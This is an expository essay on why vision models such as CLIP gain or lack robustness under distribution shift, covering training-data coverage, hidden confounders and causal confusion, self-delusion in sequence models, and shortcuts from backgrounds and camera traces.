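ImageNetV2, a later test set meant to be collected the same way as ImageNet's, gives a simple example. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on it and CLIP models about 6. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the curve predicts 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model with that ImageNet score would get 69%, so its effective robustness would be 6 points. With $w = 1$, the curve predicts about 69% on ImageNetV2 for an ImageNet model that scores 80% on ImageNet. A model that matches this prediction is as accurate as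 the CLIP model on the new images but has no effective robustness.

As of 2020, most techniques meant to make models robust produced no effective robustness to natural shifts, which arise from how people take and collect pictures rather than from computer-made distortions. Among the most accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, though training on more data did not always help. OpenAI then trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported large gains in effective robustness for every CLIP model used without further training. These models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

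### Tracing the gain to the training images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which of them explained its robustness. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone by showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one set of models on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

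They also ran the test in the other direction, using 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet against CLIP's 37.9%, and had similar effective robustness. The gain also didn't come from the wording of the prompts or from CLIP's contrastive training objective, which pulls matching pairs together, so the training distribution was the remaining explanation. If so, captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

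Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six sources of captioned images and found that none was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed at odd angles against unusual backgrounds. They then mixed Flickr images with images from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The mixture's effective robustness fell between those of its two sources, whether they kept the total at 15 million images or used all 30 million.

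A simple model explains both this dilution and the irrelevance of size. In it, each source has a direction $\theta$ that separates two classes, and each test set has a signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$ (a different quantity from the effective robustness above). For large datasets, the line relating the two accuracies has the slope

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})} = \frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shifted}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\,\rho_{\text{shifted}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ImageNet}}, \theta_{\text{train}})\,\rho_{\text{ImageNet}}}.$$

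The number of training images multiplies the numerator and denominator on the left equally, so it cancels. More data therefore moves a model along its line but not above it. Pooling two sources averages their directions, much as pooling domains averaged $s$ in the table above, so the new slope is between the two original slopes. In this model, then, more varied data doesn't always improve robustness. Adding a source helps with a particular shift only if it resembles the shifted images, relative to ImageNet, more than the existing data do.

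Measured effective robustness also depends on the reference test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) points out that ImageNet matches the training data of an ImageNet model but not of CLIP. With a Flickr test set as the reference instead, the ImageNet models appeared to be the robust ones. The paper therefore predicts accuracy under shift from two test sets at once, one matching each kind of training data. With this change, average effective robustness for models trained on up to 15 million LAION images fell from 5.96 points to zero.

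This correction is right for testing whether CLIP has a special ability to generalise, but it may exclude robustness that users value. A test set drawn from LAION presumably includes some of LAION's drawings and odd viewpoints. A model that does well on these will also do well on the "shifted" sets, but the corrected measure does not count that success.

### Training CLIP on photographs alone

Fang and colleagues had shown that the training distribution mattered, but not which aspect of it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the most obvious explanation, that CLIP recognises sketches and paintings because it trained on them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed near-duplicates of the test images from LAION and found that CLIP still generalised well. But this had left in at least 11 million pictures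 that matched the test images in style without duplicating them, such as a drawing of a different dog.

This time they removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as renditions. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set were correct. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers left 64% of 200 million deduplicated LAION images unassigned. The rest became LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way, because several contained images of the wrong kind.

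They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets with different contents. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
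| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs held up. On most rendition test sets, the photographs-only model's accuracy stayed near 0.4 times that of the random-LAION model, from 4 million training images to 57 million. Nothing in that range suggests that more photographs would close the gap, though CLIP's original training set was seven times as large as the largest one here.

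The researchers didn't control which objects appear in each collection, so removing renditions may also have removed objects that people draw more often than they photograph. This could explain part of the drop but can't easily explain most of it, since the losses occurred on nearly all the rendition sets and on none of the natural ones.

They also varied the mix of photographs and renditions while keeping the total size fixed, and overall accuracy was best when each kind made up a substantial share. (The paper is inconsistent about the ratio, giving 1:3 to 1:1 renditions to photographs in one place and 1:1 to 3:1 in another.) When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. So networks learn something from photographs that they can use on renditions, but they learn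 more from a small number of renditions than from a much larger number of additional photographs.

### Whether coverage is enough

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. On this reading, CLIP passed the old tests because its training data already included the domains that were supposed to be new to it, and the problem that causal representation learning addresses is as open as before.

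The natural reply is that users need coverage. A program that recognises sketches is no less useful for having learned from sketches. Scale also helps more with cases like the cow on the beach than the headline result suggests. On ObjectNet and two other sets of natural photographs, the model trained only on LAION's photographs had about as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION, and both had more than ImageNet models, so varied photographs alone were enough to improve recognition in unusual settings. The web may already contain enough photographs of cows on beaches, but that doesn't matter to someone who just needs the cow recognised.

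The reply works only for conditions that the training data contain. A hospital with a new type of scanner can't assume that its images were on the web, and if the training set is private it can't check. How much this matters depends on how far a model can go beyond its coverage, and Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured this directly. They trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested them on sketches of a fixed set of classes:

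- Training on natural images gave an accuracy of 19.5%.
- Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and crude line doodles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%.
- A model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%.

Varied training data that didn't directly cover the test domain thus closed about 43% of the gap, which is too much to fit the strictest version of the claim that only coverage matters. However, clip art and doodles closely resemble sketches, and Kempf and colleagues found that some added styles helped much more than others.

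Partial coverage could even reduce accuracy. When they added sketches of some classes to the varied mixture and tested on the remaining classes, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected a new shortcut, in which the model treats every sketch as belonging to a class it has seen in sketches. Replacing those sketches with sketches of objects outside the test vocabulary raised accuracy to 36.9%, as expected if the model was using this shortcut. Partly filling a gap in the data may therefore create a spurious correlation between style and class.

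The clearest failure was with doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes, although it had seen those other classes in every other style. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other, so the model had apparently learned doodles as a separate task.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

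Another way to test the coverage interpretation is to use images that web collections are unlikely to include. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of distorted images, no longer suits this test because noise, blur and compression artefacts are common online. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models.

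Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six image distortions to be too strange to be found on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours, another covers it with unrelated image patches ("stickers"), and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on sorting the distorted images into 16 classes, and had 19 people do the same task in a laboratory.

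The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and far outperformed the best person on the other three, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on unfamiliar distortions. The best models' success here suggests that robustness doesn't come only from training on the same distortions. But the newer models differ from the older ones in architecture and size as well as in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied data.

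Covering the distortions in training still made a large difference. A large CLIP model, pretrained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% on the mildest distortion, a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and to 24.6% on stickers. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same six distortions, its average accuracy across them rose from 57% to 88%.

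A model could also score well on LAION-C while relying heavily on shortcuts. The distortions change how a picture looks but not which objects appear where, so a fish is still usually in water. Li and colleagues think the best models very likely use background pixels, and they found that models and people tended to make different mistakes. High scores are therefore good evidence that models can cope with strange-looking images, but little evidence about whether they would recognise a cow on a beach.

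Tests of this kind are becoming harder to build. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, says that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for models trained at this scale, and that collecting data from outside their training distribution is a fundamental challenge. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because its distortions would then become familiar to the models.

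## Why more data does not remove a hidden common cause

A web-sized image collection can include as many cows on sand as cows on grass, because the ground is visible in every picture. Other common causes never appear in the data. A shop's records might list what customers wore and bought but not the weather, which influenced both, and a million more records of the same kind won't supply it. Some AI safety researchers have built an argument against relying on scale around cases like this. It runs as follows:

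- Pretraining fits a fixed dataset, and some causes of what the data describe are missing from it.
- Correlations that come from the missing causes lower the training error, so the model learns them.
- Developers then use the model to choose actions, and acting on one of the correlated variables breaks the correlation.
- The model therefore goes wrong in use, however large the dataset was.

The name for this condition, in which a model treats a mere correlation as an effect, is causal confusion.

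### Shorts and ice cream

The forum thread *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* quotes the argument's main example. Sunshine makes people both wear shorts and buy ice cream, but the model's data include only the clothes and the purchases.

Some made-up numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose people buy ice cream with probability 0.8 in sun and 0.2 under cloud. They wear shorts with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 under cloud, and shorts have no effect on what they buy. Let $Z$ be the weather, $X$ the shorts and $Y$ the purchase. Then

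$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.8 \, P(Z=\text{sun} \mid X=1) + 0.2 \, P(Z=\text{cloud} \mid X=1).$$

In a city that is sunny 80% of the time, someone in shorts is in the sun with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, so the probability that they make a purchase is 0.78. In a city that is sunny 20% of the time, the probability of a purchase by someone in shorts is 0.62.

| Data | Buys, given shorts | Buys, given no shorts | Buys under do(shorts) |
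|---|---|---|---|
| City sunny 80% of the time | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| City sunny 20% of the time | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Both cities, pooled equally | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

A model trained on the pooled data predicts 0.74 for anyone in shorts, which is too low for the sunny city and too high for the cloudy one. As before, more data in the same proportions doesn't change the prediction. Including the target city in the training set doesn't solve the problem either, because the model still averages that city's records with the other city's.

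The error is much larger if someone acts on the model's predictions. An ice cream seller who used the model to decide whether to give away shorts would expect them to raise a customer's chance of buying from 0.26 to 0.74, but the chance would be 0.50 either way. Training on the sunny city alone would make the predictions there exactly right, but the seller would still expect a gain of 0.40 from shorts that have no effect. So a model can be wrong about an intervention even without distribution shift.

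Within one city, no amount of data on these two variables can reveal the mistake, because the records would look the same if shorts really raised the chance of a purchase from 0.38 to 0.78. Comparing the two cities gives a hint, because people in shorts would buy equally often in both if shorts were the only cause. Invariant risk minimisation uses hints of this kind.

### Inferring the missing cause

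A commenter in the thread objected that a deep network can infer hidden variables on its own, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, just as Gregor Mendel inferred genetic factors without observing them. A defender of the argument replied that a model trained on fixed data may produce guesses about such variables, but that it is impossible to tell which guess is correct without domain labels or data from interventions. The defender added that Mendel needed interventions to find his factors.

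That reply seems too strong when the data contain several independent clues about the weather. Suppose the records also show who wore sunglasses, again with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 under cloud. The apparent effect of shorts is 0.48 in the pooled data but averages 0.29 among people who match on sunglasses. If the records also show sunscreen use, with the same probabilities, the apparent effect among people who match on both falls to 0.13. A network that predicts purchases from all these inputs would therefore put much less weight on shorts, even without weather data.

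Web text and photographs are full of such clues, which may be why hidden causes do less damage in practice than we would expect from the argument. But some causes leave few traces. If a doctor chooses a treatment partly on an unrecorded impression of how ill the patient looks, the patient's file may contain little that could serve as a proxy for it.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use other examples from the same domain as another source of clues. Their network predicts each label from the current input and the unlabelled inputs before it, with each training sequence drawn from a single domain. They prove that the ideal network makes the pooled prediction when it has no context. With a long context from a training domain, it approaches that domain's own $P(Y \mid X)$, provided the context reveals the domain's relevant features.

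In the ice cream example, 74% of people in the sunny city wear shorts, compared with 26% in the cloudy one. If the model has data on ten people from ten different days, and seven wore shorts, the data are about 66 times as likely to come from the sunny city as from the cloudy one. The model can then predict close to 0.78 instead of 0.74.

Their experiments show that this can work. On handwritten characters, where each writer is a domain, 100 unlabelled examples raised their method's accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. The grouping mattered, because accuracy with 100 examples was 80.9% when they mixed writers within the training sequences. Language models normally train on whole passages, which preserves some of this grouping. On tissue slides from different hospitals, however, their method scored 92.0% with no context and 90.8% with 100 examples, while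 ordinary training scored 68.6%, so the method's large lead there did not come from adapting to the new hospital.

Better predictions for each city don't correct the seller's mistake. Once the model has identified the city, the apparent effect of shorts is 0.40 in either one, only slightly better than 0.48. Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that such models might "zoom-in" on spurious correlations that predict well in a particular domain.

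Context can remove the false effect if the hidden cause stays the same throughout that context. If the model sees all ten people on one afternoon, their clothes reveal the weather as well as the city. Shorts then add nothing to the prediction, as they should. Gupta and colleagues work through a linear case where the target depends on one input and on the domain's average of a second. Regression on the two inputs alone gives the first a biased weight, but including the domain averages removes the bias. A cause that differs from person to person, such as a private taste for ice cream, is harder to recover this way because other customers' clothes reveal little about it.

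### Learning from other people's experiments

Text has an advantage over sales records because it describes experiments. A report of a trial that handed out shorts at random would contain the figure 0.50 for both groups, and a model could learn this figure by reading.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". The results of an experiment remain experimental results when someone else reads about them. They use this point against a view they quote from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a system trained to fit data can never get beyond association. They also claim, more ambitiously, that a model can learn how to experiment by imitating people who do.

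One experiment tested this with small systems of five variables with randomly chosen causal links. An expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert without acting in the environment during training. In its training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network had to discover this through its own interventions. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than to rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the variables marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen.

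They then tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve this only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model can do with a good prompt, not what it would do unprompted.

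These findings weaken the claim that a fixed dataset can teach only correlations. They don't help the model with the sales records, because both the network and Chinchilla could run experiments during the test. Follow-up tests confirmed that the network needed to intervene at that point, not just observe. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they expect training in an active setting to produce more robust strategies.

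The mix of evidence in training may also matter. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) examined when data from interventions can teach language models the direction of cause and effect. A model with about one billion parameters, trained on mixed contexts, got the direction backwards in 14 of 44 simulated worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for a matched model trained without the mixture. A mixed-context model with 25 million parameters got it backwards in 19 of 50, so making the model nearly 40 times larger reduced the error rate only a little. More data does seem to help when it is about interventions. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a model's accuracy rose as researchers fine-tuned it on more questions about interventions in simulated systems.

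### When a model treats its own output as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a related fault in models that predict sequences and then act on their predictions. Imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the records leave out what the expert knew. As a predictor the model is faultless, since whichever box the expert opens does contain the prize. If the model now picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty:

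$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

They call this self-delusion and distinguish it from ordinary confounding in observed data. In the shorts example, the training records suggest an effect that doesn't exist. In the box example, everything the model has learned about the expert is true, but the error arises because the model's own choice has replaced the expert's.

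When a model treats its own actions as the expert's, the error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. If a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and treats the pull as the expert's, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best rises from 20% to 60% before it sees the result. If the arm then fails to pay, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than at the start. A model that treated its pull as an intervention would assign 8% after the same failure. In two of the three simulated runs of 20 pulls, the model that treated its pulls as the expert's mostly repeated a wrong arm. In all three runs that treated pulls as interventions, the model tried several arms and then favoured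 the best one.

Something similar could happen in conversation. In human writing, a confident statement is evidence that the writer knows something. A language model that treats its own false statement as the same kind of evidence will tend to continue as if the statement were true. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined restaurant assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has twice corrected the order to tacos.

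They stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity". Even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and results would link each of the expert's choices to knowledge that the records omit. They propose that the expert keep showing what it would do next after the model's own actions, which a fixed dataset can't provide. They add that the problem should be negligible when the model's observations reveal most of the hidden information, so a detailed prompt ought to reduce it.

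### Whether reinforcement learning changes the argument

The forum discussion *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* briefly restates the argument that models learn to predict a static dataset but must later interact with users and the world, which requires $P(X \mid do(A))$, the distribution of outcomes when they take action $A$. This description fits pretraining, the only training a model like CLIP gets. Language models now routinely go through reinforcement learning as well, so the premise of a fixed dataset no longer holds for all of their training.

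Where a model can act on the variable in question, a little experience should be enough to expose its error. If a shop gave shorts to 100 randomly chosen customers and none to 100 others, the pooled model would predict a gap of 48 percentage points in purchases. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 points, so one small trial would show that the prediction was wrong. Reinforcement learning is also well suited to correcting the fault that Ortega and colleagues describe, because its standard methods treat an agent's actions as interventions rather than evidence.

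But the correction may not reach far beyond the actions the model practises. A model that trains on programming tasks learns what happens when it edits code, but gets no information about shorts. The imitation experiments suggest it could also learn a general habit of testing its assumptions, but that would help only where it can run a test.

There is little direct evidence. A decisive study would train a language model on confounded data, add reinforcement learning in an interactive environment, and check whether the false effect had disappeared. Two studies from 2026 address parts of the question.

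*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested methods of learning from a demonstrator in simulated tasks with a hidden cause. Some of these methods, such as GAIL, don't just copy recorded actions but train by acting in the environment, with a reward for behaving like the demonstrator. When the distribution of the hidden cause changed, every method without a causal adjustment fell to nearly 0% success, while the adjusted versions kept much more of their performance. The adjustment wasn't always enough, since GAIL scored 0% with or without it on mazes for a simulated humanoid. Training in the environment therefore doesn't remove confounding if the reward is for imitation. A language model may have a partly similar problem when its reward comes from a second model trained on a fixed set of human judgements. A reward that depends on whether a program runs correctly avoids this particular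 problem.

In *CausaLab* (2026), language models chose their own interventions on simulated systems. Even with only three or four variables, language models that scored well on the task had often left more than one structural causal model consistent with their results. The study did not train models through interaction, but it suggests a limit on what such training would achieve, because a reward for task success alone would not have penalised them for skipping the experiments needed to tell those causal models apart.

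## Shortcuts that persist in models trained on web data

If varied data weaken shortcuts, models trained on billions of web images should perform well when the usual cues are misleading. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest test of this so far. It covers 194 public models, all versions or relatives of CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images.

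The models were tested on three datasets without further training, by choosing between captions for each image. ImageNet measures general recognition. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is a shortcut because few of the blond people in the dataset are men. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars, such as sports cars, from country cars, such as pickups. Its images are composites with two shortcuts, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of images where a model does worst. That group might be pickups on a city street beside a traffic light.

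They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated:

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group (one shortcut) | UrbanCars, worst group (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to be more accurate when shortcut cues agree with the correct answer, but size has almost no relation to how well a model resists two misleading cues at once. On UrbanCars, model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy where both cues agreed with the car type and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The amount of training data had correlations of 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the car type.

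Correlations across public models are weak evidence of causation because developers who build larger models often also use newer designs and cleaner data. The LAION-Natural experiment, by contrast, changed only the training images. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models, drawn from 11 sets in which the models differed only in size. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars.

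The larger model did worse on UrbanCars on average, but all of that loss comes from SigLIP and SigLIP2, relatives of CLIP trained on Google's WebLI images, where it lost about 15 points per pair. In the other families it gained about 1.5. Overall, it did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size among four models trained on LAION, which scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% from smallest to largest. The results also depend on how the captions are worded, and a different set of prompts raised the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19. In addition, a model that tends to call every car urban will do badly on country cars even if it ignores the background. The matched pairs therefore show that increasing model size does not reliably reduce reliance on shortcuts, but they don't show that larger models rely on shortcuts more.

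The evidence that data curation helps is also weaker than it first looks. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated datasets improve worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points over unfiltered ones of similar size. That figure is the gap between the average UrbanCars scores of models trained on one curated dataset (78.7%) and models trained on one web crawl (54.1%), and the two groups have different architectures. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because they are filtered and unfiltered versions of the same source. Models trained on the filtered version averaged 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 higher on CelebA, but both groups averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

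Dataset size shows a similar pattern. Models trained on LAION's 400 million images averaged 60.3% on UrbanCars, and those trained on its two billion averaged 62.2%. Models trained on a dataset of 13 million images had the lowest average, 21.2%, but they also get only 3.8% on ImageNet. Part of the correlation with dataset size may therefore arise because a model has to recognise cars before it can resist a shortcut.

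Some models resist both shortcuts. One SigLIP model scored 83.1% on ImageNet and had worst-group accuracies of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. But another model with 83.0% on ImageNet scored 31.2% on UrbanCars, so a developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the wrong one.

### How many errors come from the background

Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in 2024 to expose weaknesses specific to CLIP. Unlike UrbanCars, which uses artificial pictures, it uses real photographs from the nature-recording app iNaturalist. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as covering 45 kinds of animal and separating pictures with a typical background from those with an unusual one, such as a polar bear on grass.

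*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model tested did worse, by more than 5 points, on pictures of animals against unusual backgrounds. But the background may not be the main reason. For some models, a method meant to separate the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the gap, which remained around 10 points for one large model and around 6 for another.

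Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to trace each error to either the animal or the background. Their method divides a picture into regions, hides each region from the network in turn, and measures how much the match between picture and label falls. A small CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the typical pictures and 46.6% of the unusual ones. The method attributed only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second to the background. These background errors affected about 2.0% of the typical pictures and 3.4% of the unusual ones, so they explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most of the errors were confusions between similar categories, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

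This count may be too low. If the animal's body narrows the choice to jaguar or cheetah and the background determines which one the model picks, the method can still attribute the error to the animal.

Changing the background directly avoids this difficulty and comes close to the intervention do(B = sand) from the cow example. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from a beach to a kitchen. The small CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may also have altered the objects, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

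The researchers ran 18 CLIP-style models on the edited pictures and concluded that scale alone does not remove reliance on backgrounds. Their figures support a slightly more favourable reading, in which better models make fewer background errors, but mainly because they make fewer errors overall. The best model, a large one trained on a curated dataset, classified 65.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 52.2% for a small model. The background accounted for about 16% of the errors in both, so background errors fell from about 7.5% of all pictures with the small model to 5.5% with the large one. When the researchers also changed the scale of the object, background errors rose to about 25% of pictures for the small model and 18% for the large one.

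On UrbanCars and on Waterbirds, a set of birds against land and water backgrounds, CLIP matched the background to a caption such as "a photo of a bird" more closely than it matched the object. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) suggest that CLIP may learn these associations because birds vary a great deal in shape and colour, while water looks much the same from one photograph to the next. In training, water may therefore match captions about waterbirds more consistently than the birds do.

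Part of that finding follows from their method, because on these datasets they treated the segment with the lower match as the object. Their next step, which was to blank out everything except that segment and drop half of the image patches, gives better evidence. Worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% of its original value on Waterbirds and by 82.5% on UrbanCars, whereas it should have collapsed if they had blanked out the birds and cars by mistake. The same treatment hurt performance badly on other datasets, including a 70% relative loss on one with randomly swapped backgrounds, so blanking out the background does not help in general.

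### Traces of the camera

A person who knows about the cow problem can look for suspicious backgrounds, but some cues are invisible. JPEG compression, sharpening and the camera itself all leave faint patterns in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) investigated whether networks use these patterns to recognise what a picture shows.

They first measured whether such traces correlate with image content. About 40 million images in a cleaned version of LAION's two-billion-image collection carry camera data. The researchers sorted these images' captions into 6,238 topics and found that the camera data differed clearly between topics. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. This is probably because photographers choose a lens to suit the subject, which would make the lens's trace an anticausal feature.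 The correlation holds only as long as photographers keep making the same choices.

They then froze each trained network and trained a simple classifier to identify an image's compression settings or camera from the network's output. The classifier did much better than chance, so the networks contain this information. It did better on networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 categories, than on those trained on the usual 1,000. Compression and content are more strongly associated in the larger collection (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a bigger dataset can contain a stronger shortcut than a smaller one.

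Those networks differed slightly in other ways, so the researchers also controlled the shortcut's strength directly. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p = 0$, compression carries no information about the class, and at $p = 1$, it narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45.

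As $p$ rose, the network encoded compression more strongly and its accuracy on ordinary test images fell. Its accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, so it was using the compression to recognise the class. It also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the researchers had not linked either to the classes. At $p = 0$ the network could barely identify compression settings, and was worse at it than a network trained on the original ImageNet. This suggests that the weak natural correlation in ImageNet is enough for a network to learn from.

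A further experiment applied CLIP's training method to three subsets of the LAION images. All three had 6.4 million images, but the links between camera settings and topics were weaker in one, natural in another and stronger in the third. Each network then had to find a picture with the same content as a given one but from a different type of camera. The researchers compared its success when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given picture with its success when they did not. Wrong answers from the same type of camera reduced success most after training on the subset with the stronger links. That network was also the worst at recognising content, though this could be because the selection changed which topics appeared in the subset.

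Shared compression and resizing settings have a modest effect on accuracy in ordinary networks. Stojnić and colleagues tested a network trained on generated images and found it comparable to one trained on ImageNet. Changing which images shared a compression setting changed its accuracy by 2 points, and changing which images shared a resizing setting changed it by about 6.

This sensitivity can also be reduced. Adding random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training made an ImageNet network much less sensitive to both kinds of trace. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as paintings, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. For networks that had already finished training, the researchers added one linear layer and trained it to stop a classifier from predicting the compression settings. This also reduced sensitivity to cameras, and accuracy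 on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly. On shifted test sets, the layer helped CLIP-style models most but sometimes hurt DINOv2, a network trained without captions or labels that was less sensitive to begin with.

None of these remedies required a causal graph, but someone first had to suspect that the camera was a source of shortcuts. The remedies also have a drawback for detecting generated images, because the networks most sensitive to compression were the best at telling them from real ones.

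### Text in pictures and redness in skin

Searching inside the network can help find cues that nobody suspects. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into thousands of components that tend to respond to one recognisable thing each. For every ImageNet class, they calculated how much each component usually contributes to the prediction. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong class because one component contributed far more than usual for that class.

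One study of CLIP models found more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and some from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". In others, the picture contained misleading text or an object that often appears with the class. Larger CLIP models did better across a benchmark built from these cases, so size helps with some failures. More careful prompts also helped, especially against misleading text.

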